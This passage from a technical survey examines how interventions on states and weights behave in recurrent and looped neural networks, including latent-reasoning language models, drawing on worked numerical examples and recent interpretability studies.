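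### Sharing makes a training step larger

The gradient of a tied weight is the sum of the gradients from all its uses, and the update then applies at every use. Suppose we want to raise h_3 in the example and change each weight by 0.01 times its gradient. With three separate weights, each goes up by 0.0025, and the output rises by about 0.0019. With one tied weight, the gradient is three times as large, so the weight goes up by 0.0075. This larger increase applies at all three steps, so the output rises by about 0.0057, three times as much as with separate weights.

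*DeepLoop* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect in looped transformers. If a model visits each block R times, the bound on how much one update changes the output is up to R times as large as with separate weights. The bound reaches that maximum when the gradients from different visits all point the same way. If they point in unrelated directions, sharing weights makes little difference.

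Li and colleagues compensate by giving the old state more weight relative to what each block adds, and by starting the blocks with smaller weights. In tests on two sizes of language model, this made almost no difference when the model visited each block once, but lowered the error on held-out text at every larger number of visits. They designed the method for the worst case, which they don't claim every looped model reaches.

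*Loop-μP* (2026) likewise finds that one training step changes the state by an amount proportional to the number of loops, because every loop receives the same weight update. An analysis that treated the unrolled layers as independent would miss this effect. With the paper's corrections, the learning rate that worked best for the smallest model remained best for up to 8 loops.

Tying weights can also change which method a network learns. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained transformers to combine a sequence of symbols according to fixed rules and output the running result at every position. Ordinary transformers, whose layers have separate weights, learned to combine many parts of the sequence in parallel. Looped transformers learned to work along the sequence, solving a roughly constant number of new positions per pass. Both kinds of network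 unroll into a stack of layers, so we can't tell from the stack alone which method a network will learn.

### Temporary and permanent edits

Editing one copy of the weight in the unrolled graph corresponds to changing the network's weight for the chosen step and then restoring the old value. The last column of the first table shows such a run, with states 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. No permanent value of a gives this sequence, because the first step requires a = 0.5 and the second requires a = 1.

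A permanent edit can match the temporary one if we compare only the output after three steps. Permanently setting a = 0.63 also gives an output of about 0.25, and the match holds for every starting state because the output scales with it. At the next step the two edits give different results: the state is 0.125 with the temporary edit and 0.158 with the permanent one.

Someone who edits a weight in an unrolled network has to decide whether the change applies to one step or to every step. If the software stores a separate weight for each step, changing only one of them creates a network that the original program cannot run without extra instructions. Developers who want to repair a model usually need a permanent edit, which changes the weight at every step, and tests at single steps can mislead them about which part of the model to change.

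*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) examines how language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same text. In a model called E2B, switching off parts of the network for a single token (a word or piece of a word) had the strongest effect in layers 13 to 15, but the permanent weight edit that worked was in layers 10 and 12. According to the paper, the single-token test finds where the model commits to the repeated token, while a permanent edit can change whether the text enters the loop at all. Finding that edit required generating whole texts with the edited weights.

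If someone makes a lasting change to a transformer's weights halfway through a text, later tokens are processed with the new weights but still attend to cached keys and values that the old weights produced, so the result can differ from a run that used the new weights from the start. An exact graph shows this if it includes the cache and has separate copies of the weights for the steps before and after the change.

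### When weights change during the run

So far the weights have been constant during each run. If the network learns while it runs, they carry information from step to step and so belong to the hidden state. Suppose the weight grows with the activity of the unit:

h_t = a_{t-1}·h_{t-1}

a_t = a_{t-1} + 0.5h_t

The subscript on a now marks its value after that step, not a copy of a constant weight. The graph has a chain of a's as well as a chain of h's, and over time, arrows run from each chain to the other.

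| Step | h | a | h, with h_1 set to 1 | a, with h_1 set to 1 | h, with a_1 set to 1 | a, with a_1 set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.938 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.352 | 1.113 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.625 | 1.563 |

Setting h_1 to 1 also raises the weight, which raises every later state. A graph with the recorded weights, 0.75 and 0.938, fixed as constants would give h_3 = 0.703 instead of 1.5.

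Setting a_1 to 1 changes the weight at one moment, but the change lasts because later weights are computed from it. This is an intervention on part of the state. Holding the weight at 1 from step 1 onwards would be a different intervention, because it would also stop learning, and h would stay at 0.5. The learning rule still has a constant, the 0.5 in the second equation, which can have a parameter node.

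Learning during the run also complicates the gradient. Real-time recurrent learning avoids the backward pass by carrying the gradient forward. For the original example, the program keeps a number M_t, the effect of the weight on the current state:

M_t = a·M_{t-1} + h_{t-1}

Starting from M_0 = 0, this gives 1, 1 and 0.75, and the last value matches the total found before. The first term carries forward the effect of earlier uses, and the second adds the latest use. The gradient is available at every step, so the program can update the weight immediately.

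Once the weight changes, M no longer matches the gradient for either the old or the new value. Suppose a changes from 0.5 to 1 after step 2. Then M_3 is 1 × 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, but the true gradient is 0.75 for a constant weight of 0.5 and 3 for a constant weight of 1. M_3 differs from both because it combines terms computed with different values of a. Marschall and colleagues note that the method matches backpropagation through time in the limit of a small learning rate, when the weights barely change.

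It also takes a lot of memory. A fully connected network with n units has about n² weights, and the program has to store the effect of each weight on each unit. For 1,000 units, that is about a billion numbers. Backpropagation through time stores the states instead, which takes 100,000 numbers for 100 steps.

### Scaling neurons in a network that imitates a hidden Markov model

It isn't always obvious whether an experiment has changed activities or weights. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks that received only random noise as input to imitate systems that switch at random between a few hidden states, each of which favors certain outputs. In their main example, a 150-unit network imitated a two-state system. The network's activity stayed in one region for a while and then moved quickly to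 another.

They identified two groups of three "kick neurons", one for each direction, that seemed to start these moves. Larger groups of neurons appeared to add up the noise and drive the kick neurons. To test this, they multiplied either the activity of the kick neurons or the noise drive reaching them by a factor μ, and compared 60-step runs with the same starting state and the same noise.

| Intervention | Result |
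|---|---|
| Kick neurons' activity or noise drive multiplied by 0 | The network stays in its current region |
| Kick neurons' activity or noise drive multiplied by 2 | The network moves past the other region |
| Same manipulation of neurons outside the noise-adding groups | The network still switches |

Torre and colleagues describe the first intervention as acting on activities, and they don't report editing the recurrent weights. But it lasts for the whole run, and in this network it is equivalent to a weight change. The rule is

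h_t = max(0, U h_{t-1} + A x_t)

where x_t is the noise. For any μ that isn't negative, μ·max(0, z) equals max(0, μz). Multiplying a neuron's activity by μ at every step therefore gives the same states as multiplying all the weights into that neuron by μ. With μ = 2 and a = 0.5, the one-unit example does exactly this, since doubling h_t at every step turns h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} into h_t = h_{t-1}. Doubling it at one step only would raise h_3 to 0.25, not to 1.

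The target of the second intervention is less clear. The paper describes it once as changing the noise drive that arrives through connections from the noise-adding groups, and once as removing the input noise to those groups. The first description would make it equivalent to scaling some entries of U, and the second to scaling some entries of A. Under either description, the intervention leaves the stored weights unchanged but acts as a weight change while it lasts.

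The experiment is good evidence that switching depends on the kick neurons, especially because the control manipulation left switching intact. It is weaker evidence that a burst of activity in these neurons triggers a particular switch. Silencing them throughout changes the rule for the whole run, and Torre and colleagues found that this also removed the network's tendency to cycle, so the network settled at a single point. Silencing them for one step just before a switch would test more directly whether their activity triggers it.

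### Transient and lasting effects

Medicine has a similar problem, because a treatment can change a patient's condition temporarily or change how the disease develops. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (Steele, Weinberger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a mathematical model of a tumor. If a treatment removes 60% of the target cells on day 10, the tumor grows back along its old curve, ten days late, and eventually reaches the same size as without treatment. If a treatment instead changes a parameter, such as the largest volume that one type of cell can reach, the tumor follows a curve that was impossible before.

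They propose a new kind of null effect to distinguish these cases. An intervention has no effect on a system's dynamics if what happens afterwards could also have happened without it, from some other starting state and starting time. Setting h_1 to 1 in the first example has no effect on the dynamics, because the states 1, 0.5 and 0.25 also occur in an undisturbed run that starts one step later. Changing a to 1 does have an effect, because with a = 0.5 no run stays at 1.

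Steele and colleagues call something a parameter if it affects the system but the system doesn't affect it. This criterion fits recurrent networks well, since a weight that learns during the run counts as part of the state, while a constant input works like a parameter. In a Huginn-style looped transformer, for instance, every pass reads the same encoded prompt, so the prompt can have one node with an arrow into each pass, like a weight.

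Whether a change is to a state or a parameter doesn't determine how long its effect lasts, though. In the network h_t = tanh(2h_{t-1}) from an earlier section, one push can move the state permanently to a different equilibrium. Steele and colleagues allow for this but don't count it as a change in the dynamics, because the new equilibrium was already possible. Conversely, the effect of a weight change can end once someone restores the weight.

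Holding a state fixed can also look like changing a weight. If an experimenter holds h at 1 at every step, the run looks the same as with a = 1, although no parameter has changed. The claim that interventions on states leave the dynamics unchanged therefore applies only after the intervention ends.

Steele and colleagues developed the test for systems whose rules don't depend on time, but a network may receive a different input at every step. A fair comparison therefore has to use undisturbed runs that receive the same later inputs. Their definition also compares averages, so it can miss a change in randomness. For example, if h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + e_t, where the noise e_t has an average of 0, doubling the size of the noise changes the mechanism but not the average path.

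## What have interventions at single time steps shown in trained networks?

Researchers can change a trained network's state at one time step, let the run finish, and compare the result with an undisturbed run. This measures the effect of the change without any graph. An unrolled graph derived from the program's code can be exact for such experiments. In some studies, researchers also draw a second graph from the measured effects. That graph is an estimate that depends on what they replaced and how they measured the result.

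### Removing one thought at a time

Li and colleagues tested language models that take six latent steps before they answer. Some were Coconut models. Others were CODI models, which also feed hidden vectors back but learn by matching the hidden states of a teacher that writes its reasoning in words. Both kinds came in three sizes, based on GPT-2, Llama 3 1B and Qwen3 4B. The variable for each step is the whole vector that the model feeds back. As the section on exactness explained, a graph of these variables can be exact for replacing whole thoughts even though it omits the cache.

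The main experiment replaced one of the six thoughts with zeros, recomputed everything after it, and counted how often the final answer changed. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, several models changed 10% to 20% of their answers, or more. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the share was mostly below 10%. The share also depended on which step was replaced, and in several cases it was highest for a middle step. Coconut models generally changed more answers than CODI models of the same size, and stronger base models changed fewer.

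The steps are therefore not interchangeable, but these figures don't measure how much each one helps, because they also count changes from wrong to right. If zeroing a thought spoils 10 answers out of 100 and corrects 10 others, 20% of the answers change but accuracy stays the same. Even when zeroing a thought changes few answers, the model may still use it, because Li and colleagues changed only one thought at a time and another may hold the same information.

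They also stopped the latent reasoning after each step and made the model answer immediately. On CommonsenseQA, the share of solved problems rose quickly over the first few steps and then leveled off. On GSM8K, it often kept rising until step 6. However, they count a problem as solved by step k if the model answers correctly after any step up to k, so the share can never fall and lucky guesses raise it. CommonsenseQA questions have five options, so a model that made a new random guess after every step would be right 20% of the time at each step but would be counted as solving 74% of the problems by step 6. Real models don't guess independently at each step, so the distortion is probably smaller, but the CommonsenseQA curve is hard to interpret.

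*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the accuracy after each step. It tested the looped model Ouro on 200 GSM8K problems without letting it write out any reasoning. Ouro answered 6.5% correctly after one loop, then 20.0%, 22.5% and 23.0% after two, three and four. The gain from the second loop to the fourth is small enough to be chance. The paper notes that part of the large gain at the second loop may come from a weak output after the first.

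### Could the network ever reach a zero vector?

An exact graph gives the right values after any replacement, including zeros, so zeroing a thought is a legitimate intervention. It is less clear what we can infer from the result about ordinary runs. If a program rescales every vector to a fixed length before feeding it back, no ordinary run can produce a vector of zeros. Zeroing a thought then gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training. The answer may change because this input is strange, not because the model needed the information in the thought. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

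In a CODI model based on Llama, replacing a thought with zeros gave a similar pattern across steps to five other replacements: the average of all thoughts, the average thought at that step, each of these averages with random noise added, and the original thought with noise added. The weaker replacements changed fewer answers, but the similarity makes it unlikely that the pattern is specific to zeros. However, an average can also be a state the model cannot reach. If all the thoughts lay on a circle, for example, their average would be near the center, where there are no thoughts.

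The choice of replacement can matter more than the number of steps it affects. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, tried several edits on models that reason in the same way as Coconut:

| Edit | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Remove all but the first thought | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early thought in a direction that supports the answer | 21.5% |
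| Push an early thought along the gradient that favors the correct answer | 24.1% |

The last two edits changed only the vector's direction, not its length, yet each changed about twice as many answers as removing every thought. The researchers chose these directions for their effect on the answer, so the result shows that the later computation is sensitive to an early thought, but not that this thought normally determines the answer. Chang and colleagues also conclude that the early thoughts are critical. The removal figures support this weakly, since keeping the first thought prevented only 2% of answers from changing.

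How well a network tolerates a disturbance also depends on its design. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) distinguishes carry loops, such as Ouro, from re-read loops, such as Huginn, which receive the prompt again at every pass. In every carry model, adding noise four times as large as the state entering the loop reduced the output to broken or unrelated text. Re-read models start from a random state and are trained to reach the same word from any starting point. Such a model may recover from a damaged state by reading the prompt again, so an unchanged answer might not show that the model doesn't use the state.

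### From measured effects to a drawn graph

To trace how the effect of a thought spreads, Li and colleagues set thought t to zero, stopped at a later step s, and measured how much the model's support for the correct answer had changed. They went through the correct answer one token at a time, compared the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the intervention, and averaged the differences:

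W_{t,s} = average of KL(p_s ‖ p_s with thought t set to 0)

Here p_s is the model's probability distribution for the next token if it answers after step s. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are the same and is larger the more they differ. The average is over all answer tokens and all problems.

Six steps give 15 pairs of an earlier and a later step, so the matrix W has 15 values. To simplify the drawing, the researchers dropped every value below 10% of the largest one and kept only the strongest arrow out of each step. This leaves at most five arrows, so at least ten pairs have no arrow, whatever the model does. Suppose the effects of step 1 on steps 2 to 6 are 0.50, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.49. Of these, the drawing would show only the effect on step 2, although the effect on step 6 is almost as strong. A missing arrow therefore doesn't mean there is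 no effect.

The full matrices are better evidence, and Li and colleagues use them for their summary figures. For comparison, they trained models to reason in words and divided the text into up to six steps. On GSM8K, at least 60% of the total influence in those models ran between neighboring steps. The share was much lower in the latent models, where more of the influence skipped intermediate steps and ended at the last two. In Coconut models, the strongest arrow often ran directly from an early step to the final one.

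Even the full matrix shows only how thoughts affect answers, not how they affect one another. In the researchers' own causal model, the answer depends on every thought, not just the latest, so zeroing thought 1 can change the answer given after step 6 without changing thought 6. If a model's thoughts didn't affect one another and its answer were their sum, raising thought 1 by one would raise the answer after every later step by one. The matrix would show a strong influence of step 1 on step 6, but the exact unrolled graph would have no path from thought 1 to thought 6. Finding out whether thought 6 changed requires comparing its vector in the runs with and without the intervention.

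The results also depend on how an answer is read out. In another experiment, Li and colleagues used yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently on different attempts, and measured how much support the less likely answer still had at each step. The model seemed to have settled on one answer early when they scored both in a fixed sentence, but when they used a separate probe, both answers kept considerable support until the last step. The influence matrix relies on scoring a fixed answer text, so another readout might give a different matrix.

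### Copying a state from another run

Researchers can avoid unreachable vectors by copying a state that the network really produced, but for a different input. This technique is called activation patching. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used it on a small CODI model with three layers and six thoughts. Each problem has three inputs and two calculations, which keep only the remainder after division by 50:

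s_2 = x_1·x_2 + 1

s_3 = s_2·x_3 + 1

The answer is s_3. The researchers changed x_2 in the prompt, which usually makes the model's answer wrong, and then copied one internal state at a time from the original run into the changed run. Copying the first thought restored the right answer in about 80% of cases, and copying the second did so in about 70% at the earlier layers. Copying any later thought never restored it. After a change to x_3, copying a thought never restored the answer, but copying the state at the answer position always did. The model therefore seems to carry s_2 through its early thoughts and to read x_3 directly from the prompt.

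Although s_2 could be decoded from all six thoughts, this doesn't prove that the model uses them all. Blocking the answer position from attending to any thought or to the markers around the thoughts reduced accuracy to 3.8%, and allowing it to attend to just one of the first four thoughts restored most of the accuracy. The third and fourth thoughts can therefore supply s_2, even though copying a correct version of either into a spoiled run had no effect, probably because the first two thoughts in that run still supplied the wrong value. Repairing a single step in a spoiled run can thus miss a contribution that is visible when that step is the only one kept in a good run.

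The pattern also depended on the problem. With four or more calculations, Liang and Pan could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate results. They attribute this to arithmetic that discards information. With remainders after division by 50, for example, multiplying either 3 or 8 by 10 gives 30, so later results don't depend on which number was multiplied. When they divided by a prime number instead, so that only multiplying by zero could discard information this way, accuracy dropped and the traces of intermediate results mostly weakened or disappeared.

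Chang and colleagues copied the entire sequence of thoughts from one problem to another. This changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% when they copied reasoning written in words. They conclude that the sequence carries a reasoning plan that the model can use elsewhere, but their results support a much weaker claim. Their evidence is a measure of direction, which was 48.3% for thoughts and 30.0% for words. If this is the share of cases that moved toward the other problem's answer, 48.3% is about what one would expect if movements in either direction were equally likely. Copying the thoughts may have had little effect because the model could still read the original problem in its prompt. Ding and colleagues found something similar in their 8-billion-parameter models.

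### Patching single passes of a looped transformer

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on a task with a known value for every intermediate step. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node ring in random order, then gives a start node and a number of hops. The network has to output the node reached after that many hops. In the main design, it runs a block of four layers eight times.

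The researchers took the state after one pass on a second prompt, with the same ring but a different start node, and copied it into the first run. They copied only two positions in the text, the one just before the answer and the answer's first digit. For six-hop walks, two of three networks always finished the second prompt's walk if the copy came after the second pass or later. The third did so only from the sixth pass onwards. This is good evidence that those two positions hold the network's place in the walk and that later passes continue from there. With an earlier copy, the network can presumably still recover the first prompt's start node from the text.

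In a harder test, the second prompt had the same start node but a different ring. If the copied state held only the current node, the network should continue from that node along its own ring. Only one of five networks did this, and none did in a design that ran two layers 16 times. The copied positions must therefore hold something besides the current node, or the rest of the network must hold information that conflicts with it. An exact graph for this experiment needs separate nodes for the text positions, because copying two positions leaves the others unchanged.

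Zhang and colleagues studied looped transformers that combine a sequence of symbols, working from left to right. In two of these networks, they replaced the state at one position after one pass. The damage never reached earlier positions. It reached later positions whose results were still unfinished, but not those whose results were already complete. Earlier positions may have been unaffected simply because they receive no input from later ones. Most of the networks are given no information about position, so they could hardly learn an order-dependent task unless each position received input only from itself and earlier positions. The result for completed positions is more informative, because the graph does have a path to them from the replaced state.

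Networks also differed in what happened to a finished result when the researchers replaced it with one from another input:

| Network | Finished positions damaged by a replacement | Results kept after copying from another input |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 24 symbols | 95% | 97% to 100% |
| Trained on 60 symbols | 2% | 2% |

The network with 60 symbols repaired the damage, usually within one pass, and returned to the answer for its own input. The other network stored each result once and never corrected it. Someone who checked only the first network's final output might conclude that its stored results were irrelevant.

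Skipping a pass is a simpler experiment, but Zhang and colleagues show that it reveals nothing once the state has settled, since another pass would have left the state unchanged. Skipping one pass left every solved example correct in all 50 models with enough solved examples to test. If every pass applies the same function with the same input, skipping the second of 20 passes also gives exactly the same output as skipping the nineteenth, because either way the function is applied 19 times. Skipping therefore cannot show that two passes play different roles in such a model, whereas overwriting the state after a chosen pass can.

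Recent interventions on state-space models have mostly selected parts of the network, not time steps. In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) studied heads (groups of units within a layer) in Mamba-2 that respond strongly to boundaries in the text, such as line breaks. Switching off another set of heads, with almost no overlap, had at least as large an effect as switching off these. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) copied or zeroed chosen dimensions within a layer. Switching off a head throughout a text is close to a weight intervention, as with the kick neurons of the previous section. The Mamba-2 heads respond at particular tokens, so an obvious next experiment would be to switch them off only at those tokens.

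### Windows of time and changing connections

Ordinary recurrent networks pose a similar problem, because a unit may matter only briefly. To find out when, *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, switches off units during a limited window of time steps. It also calculates the Jacobian, a table of how much a tiny change in each unit would change every unit at the next step.

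A small example shows why the table can change while the weights stay the same. Let

b_t = max(0, a_{t-1} − 1)

When a is 2, raising it slightly raises b at the next time step by the same amount. When a is 0.5, raising it slightly has no effect, because b stays at 0. The weight from a to b is 1 in both cases. But the Jacobian is reliable only for small changes. Raising a from 0.5 to 3 raises b from 0 to 2, even though the Jacobian entry for a's effect on b is zero at 0.5. Switching units off tests a large change directly, so it makes sense to use both methods.

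The result is a separate estimate of the effective connections at different times in a run. It includes only the connections that matter for a task, selected using measured effects and local approximations, whereas the exact unrolled graph would include every connection that the program uses.

The researchers first tested the method on artificial tasks with known mechanisms. It recovered the working circuits with high precision and was more robust than methods that select units by correlation. This check is valuable because Li and colleagues had no known mechanism to compare their influence graphs with. High precision, in the strict sense, means that most of the selected units belong to the circuit. A method that selected only 5 units, all from a 20-unit circuit, would have perfect precision but miss the other 15.

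They then trained networks with anatomical constraints on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior data, which come from mice performing a visual task. The method indicated that VIP neurons, a type of inhibitory neuron, help process unexpected stimuli, and that their contribution depends on timing, which analyses averaged over time miss. The interventions acted on the networks and not on mouse brains, so these findings are hypotheses to test in mice.

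### Do steps with the same weights play the same role?

The counting networks of Grant and colleagues provide a direct test. The researchers looked for one translation between a network's hidden state and a counting program that would work at every time step. The program has the rising and falling count described earlier, and a phase, which records whether the network is reading or writing. The translation multiplies the hidden state h by a rotation matrix Q and assigns some of the resulting coordinates to the count. To swap the count, they calculate

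h_new = Q⁻¹[(1 − D)Q·h_target + D·Q·h_source]

The matrix D selects the count's coordinates. The new state takes those coordinates from the source run and the rest from the target run.

Suppose the target network has read 8 symbols and written 2, so 6 remain. The source network is still reading and has a count of 3. If the translation is right, the target network should write 3 more symbols after the swap and then stop. Grant and colleagues chose the time steps in the two runs independently, so a state from step 3 could supply the count for step 11. They fitted Q on 10,000 swaps and tested it on separate ones. For LSTMs, they used both lists of numbers that the network carries, so the swap acted on the complete state.

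Requiring the same translation Q at every step is demanding. An earlier section described a network that stores the counts 1, 2, 3 and 4 as −1, 2, −3 and 4. Copying the −3 from step 3 into step 2 makes the next state 2, but the count should go from 3 to 4, which the network would store as −4 at step 3. The network counts correctly when left alone, but no single translation gives the right count after states are swapped between odd and even steps.

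The swaps worked well in recurrent networks that read and wrote different symbols, which is strong evidence that the count plays the same role at different steps. They failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, so the networks match the program only approximately. Swapping individual units worked much less well. In one LSTM with 20 units, two units closely tracked the count, but swapping both gave the right behavior only 39.9% of the time.

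Networks that used the same symbol for reading and writing mostly failed the test. Replacing the rotation with a more flexible linear map raised the success rate above 95%. But the same kind of map worked equally well for a different program, which keeps separate counts of symbols read and written. Success therefore no longer showed which program described the network better.

The evidence for constant roles in looped language models is mainly observational. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) recorded four models over many passes. In three, the state after each layer approached its own fixed point, so the model went through the same cycle of states at every pass. The states of the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting, although its attention patterns stayed similar over the first eight passes. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped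 language models* likewise found no model in which attention heads changed roles between passes.

But a layer can do the same kind of work at every pass and still matter more at some passes than at others. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), looped transformers had to follow chains of facts. A network trained with eight passes on chains of up to 12 facts could handle chains of 19 when it ran for more passes. Each pass through the same block increased the correct answer's lead over the strongest wrong answer until the lead peaked, and later passes reduced it.

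Progress per pass also varies. The four-layer networks of Sesodia and colleagues typically needed about two passes for the first hop and later made two hops in a single pass. Those networks add a different learned vector before each pass, which may contribute to the difference. But the model in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* advanced at different rates on different prompts, which the pass number alone cannot explain.

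Models can also differ in how they retain a concept from pass to pass. According to *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Ouro loses a concept at the boundary between two loops and derives it again in the next loop. In Huginn, a concept that appears by the second or third pass remains readable through all 16, but the repeated input of the prompt, rather than the recurrent state, keeps it there. Erasing such a concept from Huginn's state after one pass might therefore have little lasting effect, even if the answer depends on it.
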